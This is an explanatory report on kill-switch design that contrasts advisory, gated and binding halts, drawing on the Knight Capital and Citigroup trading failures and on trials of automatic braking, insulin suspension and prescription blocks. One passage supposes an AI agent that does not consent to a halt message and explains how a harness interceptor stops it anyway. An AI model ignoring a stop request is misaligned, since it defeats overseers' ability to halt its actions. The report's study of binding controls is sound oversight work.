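# Kill-switch design: making an automated halt carry out its protective action

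## What a kill switch is and when a halt is binding

A kill switch is a mechanism that stops a system in an emergency, when an ordinary shutdown is too slow or out of reach. Examples include the red button on a lathe, the control that sends the rods into a nuclear reactor (engineers call this a scram), and the software that cancels a trading firm's orders once its losses pass a limit. An ordinary shutdown stops a machine in an orderly way that leaves it undamaged, while a kill switch gives up some of that care for speed. Its designers accept that the machine may be damaged if the alternative is an injured worker.

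Machine safety has the strictest definition. The international emergency-stop standard, in an edition since replaced (ISO, 2006), defined an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress and that a single human action starts. Trading and software use a looser definition, in which a rule, such as a loss limit or a ceiling on orders per second, can also start the halt. In this report, "kill switch" covers halts started by a person or by a rule.

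*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how societies stop dangerous machines, uses a case from the Boston transit system to argue that the hardware is not the hard part of a kill switch. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. In July, after the transit authority had run a campaign telling people to use the buttons, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't establish that the campaign made the difference, but they show that the same machine with the same button can protect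 people very well or hardly at all.

### The six links of a halt

A chain of events leads from a danger, such as excessive pressure in a vessel, to the stopped machine. The chain is easy to see in a process plant because engineers there build it out of separate parts. Perez describes the usual arrangement as sensors, logic and shutdown valves, which together bring the plant to a safe state, meaning the condition it should be in after the halt.

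1. The trigger is the measured condition, or the human command, that starts the halt. Here a sensor reads a pressure above the threshold.
2. The decision turns that reading into the conclusion that the plant must stop. A logic unit compares two numbers. A person has to notice an alarm and believe it.
3. The command carries the decision to something that can act on it, usually as an electrical signal or a message.
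4. The protective action is whatever actually reduces the harm: a valve closes and the feed stops. Engineers call the valve the final element, the last component in the chain.
5. Confirmation is evidence from outside the command itself that the action happened, such as a switch that senses the valve's position, or a falling pressure.
6. The latch keeps the plant halted until someone deliberately resets it.

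Each link can fail while the others work. At Davis station, the danger was plainly visible, but the chain failed at the decision. A common electrical fault causes a failure later in the chain. An ordinary relay switches a motor through metal contacts, which can weld together after many cycles and keep the motor running when the operator presses the stop button. Safety relays guard against this by doubling the contacts. They also add a feedback circuit, the simplest physical form of the confirmation link, which detects a weld and prevents the machine from starting again.

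The latch is the easiest part to forget. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the current ISO standard, an emergency stop must stay engaged until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not by itself restart the machine. Restarting therefore takes a separate action, which matters if someone still has a hand inside. Without a latch, a trading program that halts at a loss limit could start trading again as soon as the price rose by a cent.

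Which link is missing seems to depend on the kind of system. Perez took some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, had two language models from different laboratories code each one independently, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80 percent of these, nothing stopped the system. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores usually had someone who could have intervened in practice but no one with clear authority to do so, so the gap was at the decision. For vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, the means of stopping was mostly missing. The 80 percent figure may be too high, because an AI system that somebody stops in time may never enter an incident database. The difference between the two groups is more useful, and it counts against Perez's claim that stopping is at bottom a legal and institutional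 problem, because clearer authority would not have helped where a physical or autonomous system had no means of being stopped.

### Who must still agree after the trigger

Halts with the same trigger can have completely different effects. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody responds.

An advisory halt only produces a warning, recommendation or request, and the system keeps running unless someone or something else acts on it. A gated halt carries out the protective action unless someone overrides it. On modern trains, for example, a buzzer sounds every minute or so, and the train applies its emergency brakes if the driver does not respond. A binding halt carries out the protective action regardless of anyone's response, without further consent from an operator or the system being stopped. Some certified flight-control systems can act in this way without the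 pilots' consent.

| Grade | Who must still agree after the trigger | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A person, or the system itself, must act | The system keeps running |
| Gated | Nobody, though someone may override | The protective action follows |
| Binding | Nobody | The protective action follows |

Whether a halt is binding is a separate question from whether its trigger is automatic. A person has to press the emergency stop on a lathe, but the halt is binding from that moment. A program that computes an account's losses every second and e-mails the risk manager when they pass a limit has an automatic trigger, but its halt is only advisory. Such e-mails accomplished little at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

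How binding a halt is also depends on who initiates it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refinery employers to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. The same hazard can therefore lead to a recommendation or an order, depending on who sees it first.

Trading software has the same ambiguity. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, the help page for a trading platform's kill switch, describes a screen from which a user can cancel unexecuted orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, on the buy side, the sell side or both. When the user sends the request, the software asks for confirmation. For someone who has already decided to stop, that prompt is a sensible check against cancelling the wrong customer's orders. But if the halt begins with a loss alarm,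 a person has to hear the alarm, open the screen, choose the scope and confirm. The halt as a whole is then advisory, however quickly the cancellation runs, because a single step that waits for consent holds up everything after it.

A halt may fail because the AI agent it is supposed to stop does not consent. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, and the harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) distinguishes a halt message, which asks a running agent to stand down, from an interceptor in the harness that ends the run. The message is advisory even when it is worded as an order. The interceptor is binding because, as Perez explains, a model asked to send an e-mail only emits a request, and nothing is sent until the program that holds the e-mail account executes it. Revoking that program's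 credential or cutting its connection stops the e-mail regardless of what the model writes next.

A binding halt is not better in every case, because a stop that needs nobody's agreement also takes effect when there is no danger. An escalator that stops suddenly, for example, can throw its riders. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and injure riders this way. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

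### Fail-safe design, interlocks and dead man's switches

Engineers have long dealt with broken links through fail-safe design, in which the break itself causes the stop. The air brakes on a truck are the standard example. Springs push the brakes on, and air pressure holds them off. If a hose splits, the pressure escapes and the springs stop the truck, even if no sensor detects the leak and the driver never touches the pedal. According to Perez, the dominant practice in process plants is also for a loss of power or signal to drive the plant towards its safe state, though the main technical standard does not require this.

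The design only works if someone has correctly identified the safe state, which is often not "off". A crane holding a load overhead is safe without power only if something still holds the load. The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires that loads not creep dangerously or fall freely, even if the power supply fails completely or the operator stops operating the machine. Abruptly halting a chemical reactor can set off the runaway reaction that the halt was supposed to prevent. Machine-safety standards therefore distinguish an immediate power cut (stop category 0) from a controlled stop that cuts the power only afterwards (category 1). As with the crane, switching off the program that manages a trading account does nothing about the shares the account already holds.

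An interlock keeps a machine from running until some condition holds. For example, a press will not start while its guard is open. The interlock prevents a dangerous motion that a kill switch could only end, so there is less to undo. The equivalent in trading is a check that every order must pass before it leaves the firm. A well-documented weakness of interlocks is that people bypass them to get work done. Accident reports describe operators who did so and then reached into the machine.

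A dead man's switch acts when a signal stops arriving, whereas most kill switches wait for one to arrive. On a walk-behind lawn mower, the user holds a lever against the handle, and releasing it stops the blades. American law requires them to stop within three seconds. The switch protects a user who has fallen or fainted and cannot press a button. It fails if something other than an alert operator keeps the signal going. In the Waterfall train disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver died of a heart attack at the controls and his slumped body held the pedal down. Railways address this problem with the buzzer described above, which requires a response that an unconscious driver cannot give.

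Software uses the same device, called a heartbeat. One program sends a short message at fixed intervals, and another program acts if the messages stop. The Waterfall problem applies here too. If a trading program's heartbeat runs separately from the part that manages its orders, the heartbeat can continue after that part has frozen.

### What "halt" means for a trading account

In the trading cases, an order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity, often at a stated price or better. A resting order is one that an exchange has accepted but not yet executed, usually because the market has not reached its price. A position is what the account holds or owes as a result of executed trades. A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. The seller gets whatever price buyers are then offering, which may not be the set level. Drawdown is the fall in an account's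 value from its highest point so far to its present value. An account that peaked at $500,000 and now stands at $460,000 has a drawdown of $40,000, or 8 percent, even if its owner started with $300,000 and is still ahead.

A firm that says it has a kill switch for such an account could mean that the switch does one or more of three things. It may block new orders, but resting orders can still execute and the position still gains or loses with the market. It may cancel the resting orders, which leaves the position open, possibly without an order that was meant to limit the loss. Or it may sell the whole position, which ends the exposure at whatever price is available in a falling market.

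*Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of British law carried over from the EU, gives the official definition of "kill functionality" as an investment firm's ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could stop one faulty program only by stopping everything. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, from the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires exchanges to have a kill functionality too. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it technically cannot delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension by the market operator or the authority. Both provisions concern unexecuted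 orders, so a firm could use its kill functionality as defined and still own all the shares it had already bought.

Builders of AI agents have run into the same ambiguity. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats "stop" as a decision the designer must make separately for tools already running, open approval requests and helper agents the main agent has started, among other things. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) offers a stricter test that would also work for trading. Once the person who ordered the stop has seen it take hold, the run must cause no further effects. A trading halt that only blocks new orders would fail this test whenever a resting order executed afterwards.

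For example, an automated account might hold 10,000 shares that it bought at $100 each, with a resting order to buy 2,000 more at $96 and a stop-loss order to sell 10,000 at $95. Its owner has set a loss limit of $30,000, which the account reaches when the price falls to $97 and each share has lost $3. If the account's value peaked when it bought the shares, its drawdown is also $30,000. The price has not yet reached either order. If it keeps falling, the account's further losses depend on whether the halt blocks, cancels or closes.

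## How halts that only warn have failed

The loss limit in that example at least triggers an action when the price reaches $97. At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, and Citigroup's London securities business, the crucial limits produced only a warning or nothing at all. Regulators' near minute-by-minute reconstructions show that in each case automatic messages pointed to the error before the first bad trade or within seconds of it, yet the trading continued for about 45 minutes at Knight and 14 at Citigroup.

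### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

In 2011 and 2012, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to open on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

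The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally had a counter, a small binding halt, that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. These changes would have done no harm if the old code had been gone, but the technician who copied the new code onto the router's eight servers missed one, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.

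The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when the router received orders for pre-market trading and an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight staff about a router error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault.

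At 9:30 the eighth server began running Power Peg. Without its counter, the old code kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

Knight's senior staff saw large positions building at the open in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The exchange contacted Knight "within minutes", according to the exchange's chief executive in The Irish Times' *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The main monitoring program, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits,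 so staff had to know them already. It also lagged in heavy trading, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

Knight's technical staff looked for the cause of the fault while the router kept trading. The firm had no procedure for halting a misbehaving router, and the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect one. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This caused more parent orders to trigger the old code, now on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is a sensible first step with most software. Disconnecting the router would not have required knowing the cause, but it would have interrupted service to customers, which may have made people hesitate.

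Knight had disabled the faulty program by 10:15, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). By then, 212 parent orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It was also short about $3.15 billion in other stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and now had to buy them back. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the $2 million limit on the 33 Account. A limit connected to the router could have ended the event almost as soon as it began, because at that morning's average pace Knight would have built up $2 million of unwanted positions in under a second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, it would have taken less than a minute and a half.

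The day after the event, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a loss of about $440 million. In its third-quarter results that October, it put the loss at $461.1 million before tax, consistent with the "over $460 million" in the SEC's order. The following year, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first case under its market access rule.

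Knight knew how to build a binding halt. According to a footnote in the SEC's order, one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm had also reviewed its controls the year before, but the SEC says the review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. It did not address the fact that PMON could not stop a trading order even when it worked as intended.

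### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's failure and fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the morning. The PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, adds the history of the firm's controls in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. One of the tools for building such baskets was down, so the trader typed the sale directly into the order system. The system had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and its size in units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. It covered 349 stocks in 13 countries.

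The trader then checked the value in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. By coincidence, this matched the 58 million the trader expected, apart from the minus sign, so the trader carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Citigroup's limits included hard blocks, which cancelled an order and could not be overridden by the trader, and soft blocks, which produced a warning that the trader could override. A soft block is technically a gated halt, because the order waits until the trader answers. But the trader who had made the mistake could release the order with a single click, so in practice the soft block protected no better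 than a warning.

The PRA counted 65 messages about hard blocks among the 711. The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without reading the whole list. The hard blocks, which applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, still cancelled 58 orders. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm their sale.

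| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Cancelled by the trader in response to the pop-ups | 0 | $0 |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
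| Sold | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

Real accidents rarely allow such a direct comparison of warnings and blocks, because here the same trader faced both at the same moment, over the same basket. The warnings stopped nothing, while the hard blocks stopped 56 percent of the basket's value, even though the regulators thought Citigroup had set the $2 billion limit far too high. This is a single case, and clearer warnings might have done better. Trials that compare warnings with automatic action are better evidence on that point. The one warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because market data was missing. But the second window did show a figure, about 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell, and the trader confirmed it anyway.

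Once the orders reached the trading system, it generated 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for such alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. As European share prices fell, the covering desk telephoned other trading desks and consulted newswires to find out why. According to the PRA, the alerts on the covering desk's own monitoring system could have led it to a single desk and trader. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trading had ended. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

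The trader found the mistake at 9:07 on a risk screen. The trader expected the desk to be long by about $1.075 billion, but the screen showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The firm's New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one there eleven days later. But $4 billion is about 69 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error, such as one extra zero, would pass under that limit.

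### Six ways a warning fails

The two cases, together with earlier incidents in the PRA's notice, show six ways in which a warning can fail to stop anything.

1. Nobody reads it. Knight's 97 e-mails went to a group, and no member of the group had the job of answering them. At Citigroup, the 284 alerts reached a desk whose main work was serving outside clients. The team it was covering for had been short of staff, with one post vacant for a year.
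2. The reader cannot tell what it means. "Power Peg disabled" sounds reassuring, as if an obsolete function were safely switched off, when in fact that function was about to run. PMON had a similar weakness, because a position means little to someone who does not know its limit.
3. Someone overrides it. In November 2020, a trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders on. Traders often saw that pop-up because of problems with market data, but this time it pointed to a real fault. Internal reviews that year found that managers in a related part of the business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks. Even a hard limit is weak if the people it restrains can move it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of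 those changes raised it.
4. The person who sees the problem has no clear authority to stop it. Knight's technical staff had no rule that told them when to disconnect the router. In May 2021, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending it about 600 orders a second for one stock. A technical support team sought a trading desk's approval before it cancelled the parent order. The cancellation was complete 18 minutes after the exchange noticed the problem, long enough at that pace for about 650,000 more orders. It is unclear how much of that time the approval took.
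5. It arrives too late. The e-mail at 9:31 was correct, but by then there was nothing left to stop. Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, quotes a database company's strategist who doubted that any monitoring could keep up with the fastest traders. His objection is strong against a monitor that watches orders after they leave. It is weaker against a check that every order must pass first, such as Citigroup's hard blocks, which acted before any of the 58 orders reached the market.
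6. The limit is not connected to anything. The $2 million limit on the 33 Account is the plainest example. A connected limit can also come loose. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a redundant check in its router, and a software bug switched off the check for duplicate orders as well. Nobody noticed until the incident that May, because a check that is off produces no alerts and its silence looks like normal trading.

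Better wording and screens help with the first three failures. They do little about the others, which happen after someone has understood the warning or because there was no warning.

Adding more warnings also helps less than it seems to. Citigroup had the trader's pop-ups, a monitoring desk and a second monitoring team, and a prompt response to any of them could have prevented or shortened the incident. But all of them depended on people's attention on the morning of a public holiday, when one team was away and another was busy with clients asking about the market fall that the error had caused.

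### What each minute of delay costs

A simple formula shows where an advisory halt loses money:

loss = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

When a halt only warns, stopping the system takes four steps: a machine detects the problem, a person notices it, that person decides that the system must stop, and then they stop it. A binding halt removes the time spent noticing and deciding, which are usually the slow steps.

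| | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | First e-mail about 89 minutes before the open | Alerts within about 6 seconds |
| Notice | Senior staff saw the positions at the open | Trader saw the position after about 10 minutes |
| Decide and act | About 45 minutes | About 3½ minutes |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |

The breakdown suggests different fixes for the two firms. At Citigroup, an alarm that reached the trader immediately could have saved about ten of the fourteen minutes. At Knight, a louder alarm after the open would have saved very little time, because senior staff could already see that something was wrong. Knight needed either a rule requiring staff to disconnect the router first and investigate later, or a limit that disconnected it automatically.

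Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), published the day after the event. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $100 million if it had taken ten minutes to respond, and about $170,000 if an automatic halt had stopped trading in one second. These figures give a sense of scale, but they don't show what Knight would actually have lost if it had stopped sooner.

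One reason is that the pace of trading varied. A New York Times analysis carried by The Irish Times found that trading volume on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. The excess peaked at 9:58 and had nearly disappeared by 10:15. These figures cover the whole exchange, including other firms that joined in when they saw the activity, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's own orders.

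The larger problem is that Knight's loss depended on the prices it got when it unwound its positions, rather than growing by a fixed sum with each minute of trading. According to The Trade, the exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 148 stocks it reviewed. Popper attributes the loss to Knight selling shares whose prices its own buying had pushed up. That explains the loss on shares Knight owned, but it also had to buy back those it had sold short. The total loss came to about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion. If prices had moved in Knight's favor while it unwound, it would have lost less from the same 45 minutes of trading.

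Large positions also cost more per dollar to unwind than small ones, because a big sale pushes the price down further. Knight's orders were big enough for this to matter. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. If Knight's position grew steadily, and the cost of unwinding each dollar of it rose in proportion to the total, the loss would grow with the square of the time. The first ten minutes would have cost about $23 million instead of the $100 million implied by the average, and the last ten about $180 million. The real event was less regular than this, but an average can overstate the cost of the early minutes and understate the cost of the late ones in the same way.

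By the formula, lowering the rate also limits the loss, even if no one responds faster. The trader at Citigroup had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day, which traders do to get a better price. The slow pace that morning also gave the trader time to find the mistake. When the trader cancelled the orders, the firm had sold only $1.4 billion, or about $100 million a minute, and $24.6 billion of the orders were still free to trade.

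## Warnings and automatic action compared in trials and field data

Accident reports understate how often warnings work, because nobody writes a report when a trader reads a warning and cancels the order. A fairer test compares a warning with an automatic action against the same danger. Researchers have run such tests for cars and insulin pumps, and have compared a near-block on risky prescriptions with a hospital's usual practice. The automatic action had the larger effect in all three. In the prescribing trial, the near-block also kept drugs from patients who needed them, and the university's review board ended the trial early. A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange in November 2025 allows a fourth, much rougher comparison, between pools of money that someone could still freeze and pools that no one could.

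### Cars that warn and cars that brake

Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is closing too quickly on the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself. Carmakers used to sell both as optional extras, so some cars of a given model had them and otherwise similar cars did not.

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars that had each system with cars of the same model whose buyers had not taken the option. Cicchino worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. She used police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 to calculate how often the insured cars ran into the vehicle in front.

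| System | Reduction in rear-end crashes | Reduction in rear-end crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Low-speed braking without a prior warning | 43% | 45% |
| Warning plus braking that also works at higher speeds | 50% | 56% |

For every 100 rear-end crashes among cars with neither system, there would be 73 among cars with the warning alone and 50 among cars with both the warning and automatic braking. Adding automatic braking prevented nearly a third of the crashes that remained with the warning alone. For crashes with injuries, it prevented 45 percent of those that remained, perhaps because braking also makes the collisions it can't avoid less severe. The low-speed braking system worked only up to 19 miles per hour and braked without first warning the driver, yet it prevented more crashes than the warning alone.

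These are field data, so drivers were not randomly assigned to systems. Drivers who pay extra for a safety feature may already be more careful, which would make every system in the table look more effective. The rows also cover different manufacturers. The figures for the warning alone come from Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, while those for warning plus braking come from Acura, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo, so part of the gap could reflect better sensors or different customers. The first published figure for automatic braking, in IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), was about 40 percent. It rose to 50 percent when the institute added Fiat Chrysler's cars and another year of data from some states.

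A far larger study has since found a reduction close to the higher figure. In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, and the non-profit MITRE analyzes it. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) drew on data from 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and analyzed about 2.1 million of those crashes, according to WardsAuto. Cars with automatic braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. As of August 2026, this was the latest study on NHTSA's partnership page. Its headline figures don't separate the effect of automatic braking from that of the warning that usually comes with it, so Cicchino's comparison remains the better guide to what braking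 adds.

The same braking technology was much less effective at protecting people outside cars. It reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9 percent, according to a summary from MITRE (2025). A person stepping off a kerb is probably harder to recognize in time than the back of a car, and an automatic action can't help if it is triggered late or not at all. The researchers had not yet determined whether the systems had activated in the crashes they studied.

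*Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, an IIHS study of the heaviest class of American trucks on limited-access highways from 2017 to 2019, concluded that both warnings and automatic braking were effective. It also noted that owners can retrofit some warning systems to trucks already on the road, which brings the benefit sooner and for less money.

### Insulin pumps that suspend themselves

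Drivers are usually awake when they get a collision warning, but people with type 1 diabetes face one of their worst dangers while asleep. Many wear a pump that infuses insulin day and night, and if it delivers more than they need, their blood glucose can fall dangerously low (hypoglycemia). Low readings that last two to four hours may lead to seizures, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. A patient who has lost consciousness can't answer an alarm, so some pumps have a gated halt, which suspends insulin for up to two hours if a glucose sensor's reading falls to a set threshold and the wearer does not respond.

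Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested automatic insulin suspension in a randomized trial called ASPIRE In-Home. They enrolled 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a run-in period. For three months, everyone wore a pump and the same type of sensor. For 121 of them, the pump also suspended insulin by itself, initially at a reading of 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The other 126 had to act on low readings themselves.

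The main measure combined how far glucose fell below 65 mg/dL at night with how long it stayed there. An episode 10 mg/dL below that threshold for 98 minutes would score 980, which was the average in the group with automatic suspension. The control group averaged 1,568, so automatic suspension cut the score by 37.5 percent. The suspension group also had fewer episodes, 1.5 a week compared with 2.2 in the control group.

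That measure counted only episodes in which the patient did not touch the pump, for example to enter a blood test or change the dose. This matters for judging warnings because the measure left out the nights when someone noticed the problem and dealt with it, which could make the automatic pump look more effective than it was. But the share of all night-time readings below 70 mg/dL was also lower with automatic suspension, at 6 percent instead of 10, or about 36 minutes of a ten-hour night instead of an hour. Time below 50 mg/dL, the most dangerous range, was roughly 7 minutes a night instead of 17.

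The trial doesn't show whether the feature prevents emergencies. Four patients had severe hypoglycemia, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and all four were in the control group. If the feature made no difference, all four would be in that group by chance about one time in fifteen. One of the four emergencies began at six in the evening, outside the hours when patients in the other group had to keep the feature on. In another, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a pump set to act at 70 would have kept delivering insulin.

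Mistaken suspensions did little harm. The sensors' readings differed from true blood glucose by 13.6 percent on average, or nearly 10 mg/dL at the threshold, so some suspensions must have started when there was little or no danger. The group averaged 0.77 suspensions a night. Half ended within 12 minutes, and about a fifth ran the full two hours. Two hours after those long suspensions ended, 26 percent of readings were above 200 mg/dL, which is undesirably high. But nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis, the acute danger of going without insulin. Average glucose over the three months, measured with a standard blood test, was practically the same in both groups.

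Suspension also works slowly because it can't remove insulin that is already in the body. A third of patients' readings were still below 70 at the end of the two-hour suspensions. A halt that starts only when glucose reaches the threshold therefore comes late, so newer pumps are designed to act sooner. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes one that suspends insulin when it predicts that glucose will come close to the wearer's low limit within 30 minutes, and calls such systems more effective.

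Medtronic, which makes the pumps, paid for the trial, and its staff helped collect and analyze the data. Patients knew which pump they had, and the researchers measured the results with the same sensors that triggered the suspensions. Later trials are not much more independent. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of automatic suspension with 1,130 participants, ten of them randomized. Manufacturers funded five and gave equipment or other support to three more. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* concludes that the threshold feature reduces hypoglycemia but causes slightly more high glucose.

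The evidence is weaker for people who no longer feel their glucose falling, who might seem to need the feature most. *Current and future therapies to treat impaired awareness of hypoglycemia* cites a before-and-after study in which these patients did not spend less time below the safe range, though their glucose control improved in other ways. Researchers have since turned to pumps that automatically adjust the dose as well as suspend it.

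### A prescription block and the patients it delayed

Hospital software can warn doctors about a dangerous combination of drugs, but they often ignore the warning. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attributed the modest results of earlier systems to this low response. Their trial compared a passive alert with one that required a response, and neither blocked the order. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, also led a trial of a system that came much closer to blocking the order.

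The trial tested ways to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. From August 2006 to February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to either a "nearly hard stop" or standard practice. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, clinicians in the first group had to call the pharmacy to continue with the prescription, while those in the second saw a pop-up that was easy to override. Other accounts describe the control group differently, so the trial may not be a clean comparison between a block and an on-screen warning.

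The outcome was whether the clinician refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians placed about 8,826 orders for either drug, and 342 of them triggered an alert. Clinicians dropped the order in 111 of 194 cases (57.2 percent) under the near-hard stop and in 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) under standard practice. After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were about an eighth as high under the near-hard stop as under standard practice.

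The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that the delays lasted up to three days.

Sources disagree about how much harm this did. Penn Medicine wrote that none of the four patients came to harm, while HealthExec's *AIM Feature* called the delays clinically important and noted that all four needed immediate treatment. Strom told reporters that putting the stop in place "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. Even if all four recovered fully, the board had reason to worry about later patients, because a patient who needs warfarin may be at risk of a clot, and one who needs the antibiotic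 may have a serious infection.

The benefit and the harm are hard to weigh because the trial measured them in different units. At the control group's rate, clinicians in the near-hard-stop group would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders, so the stop changed roughly 85 additional prescriptions. That is one delayed patient for every 21 prescriptions changed. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 prescriptions would have led to serious bleeding, which the trial did not measure. The software also recorded a "desired response", the trial's measure of success, whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it.

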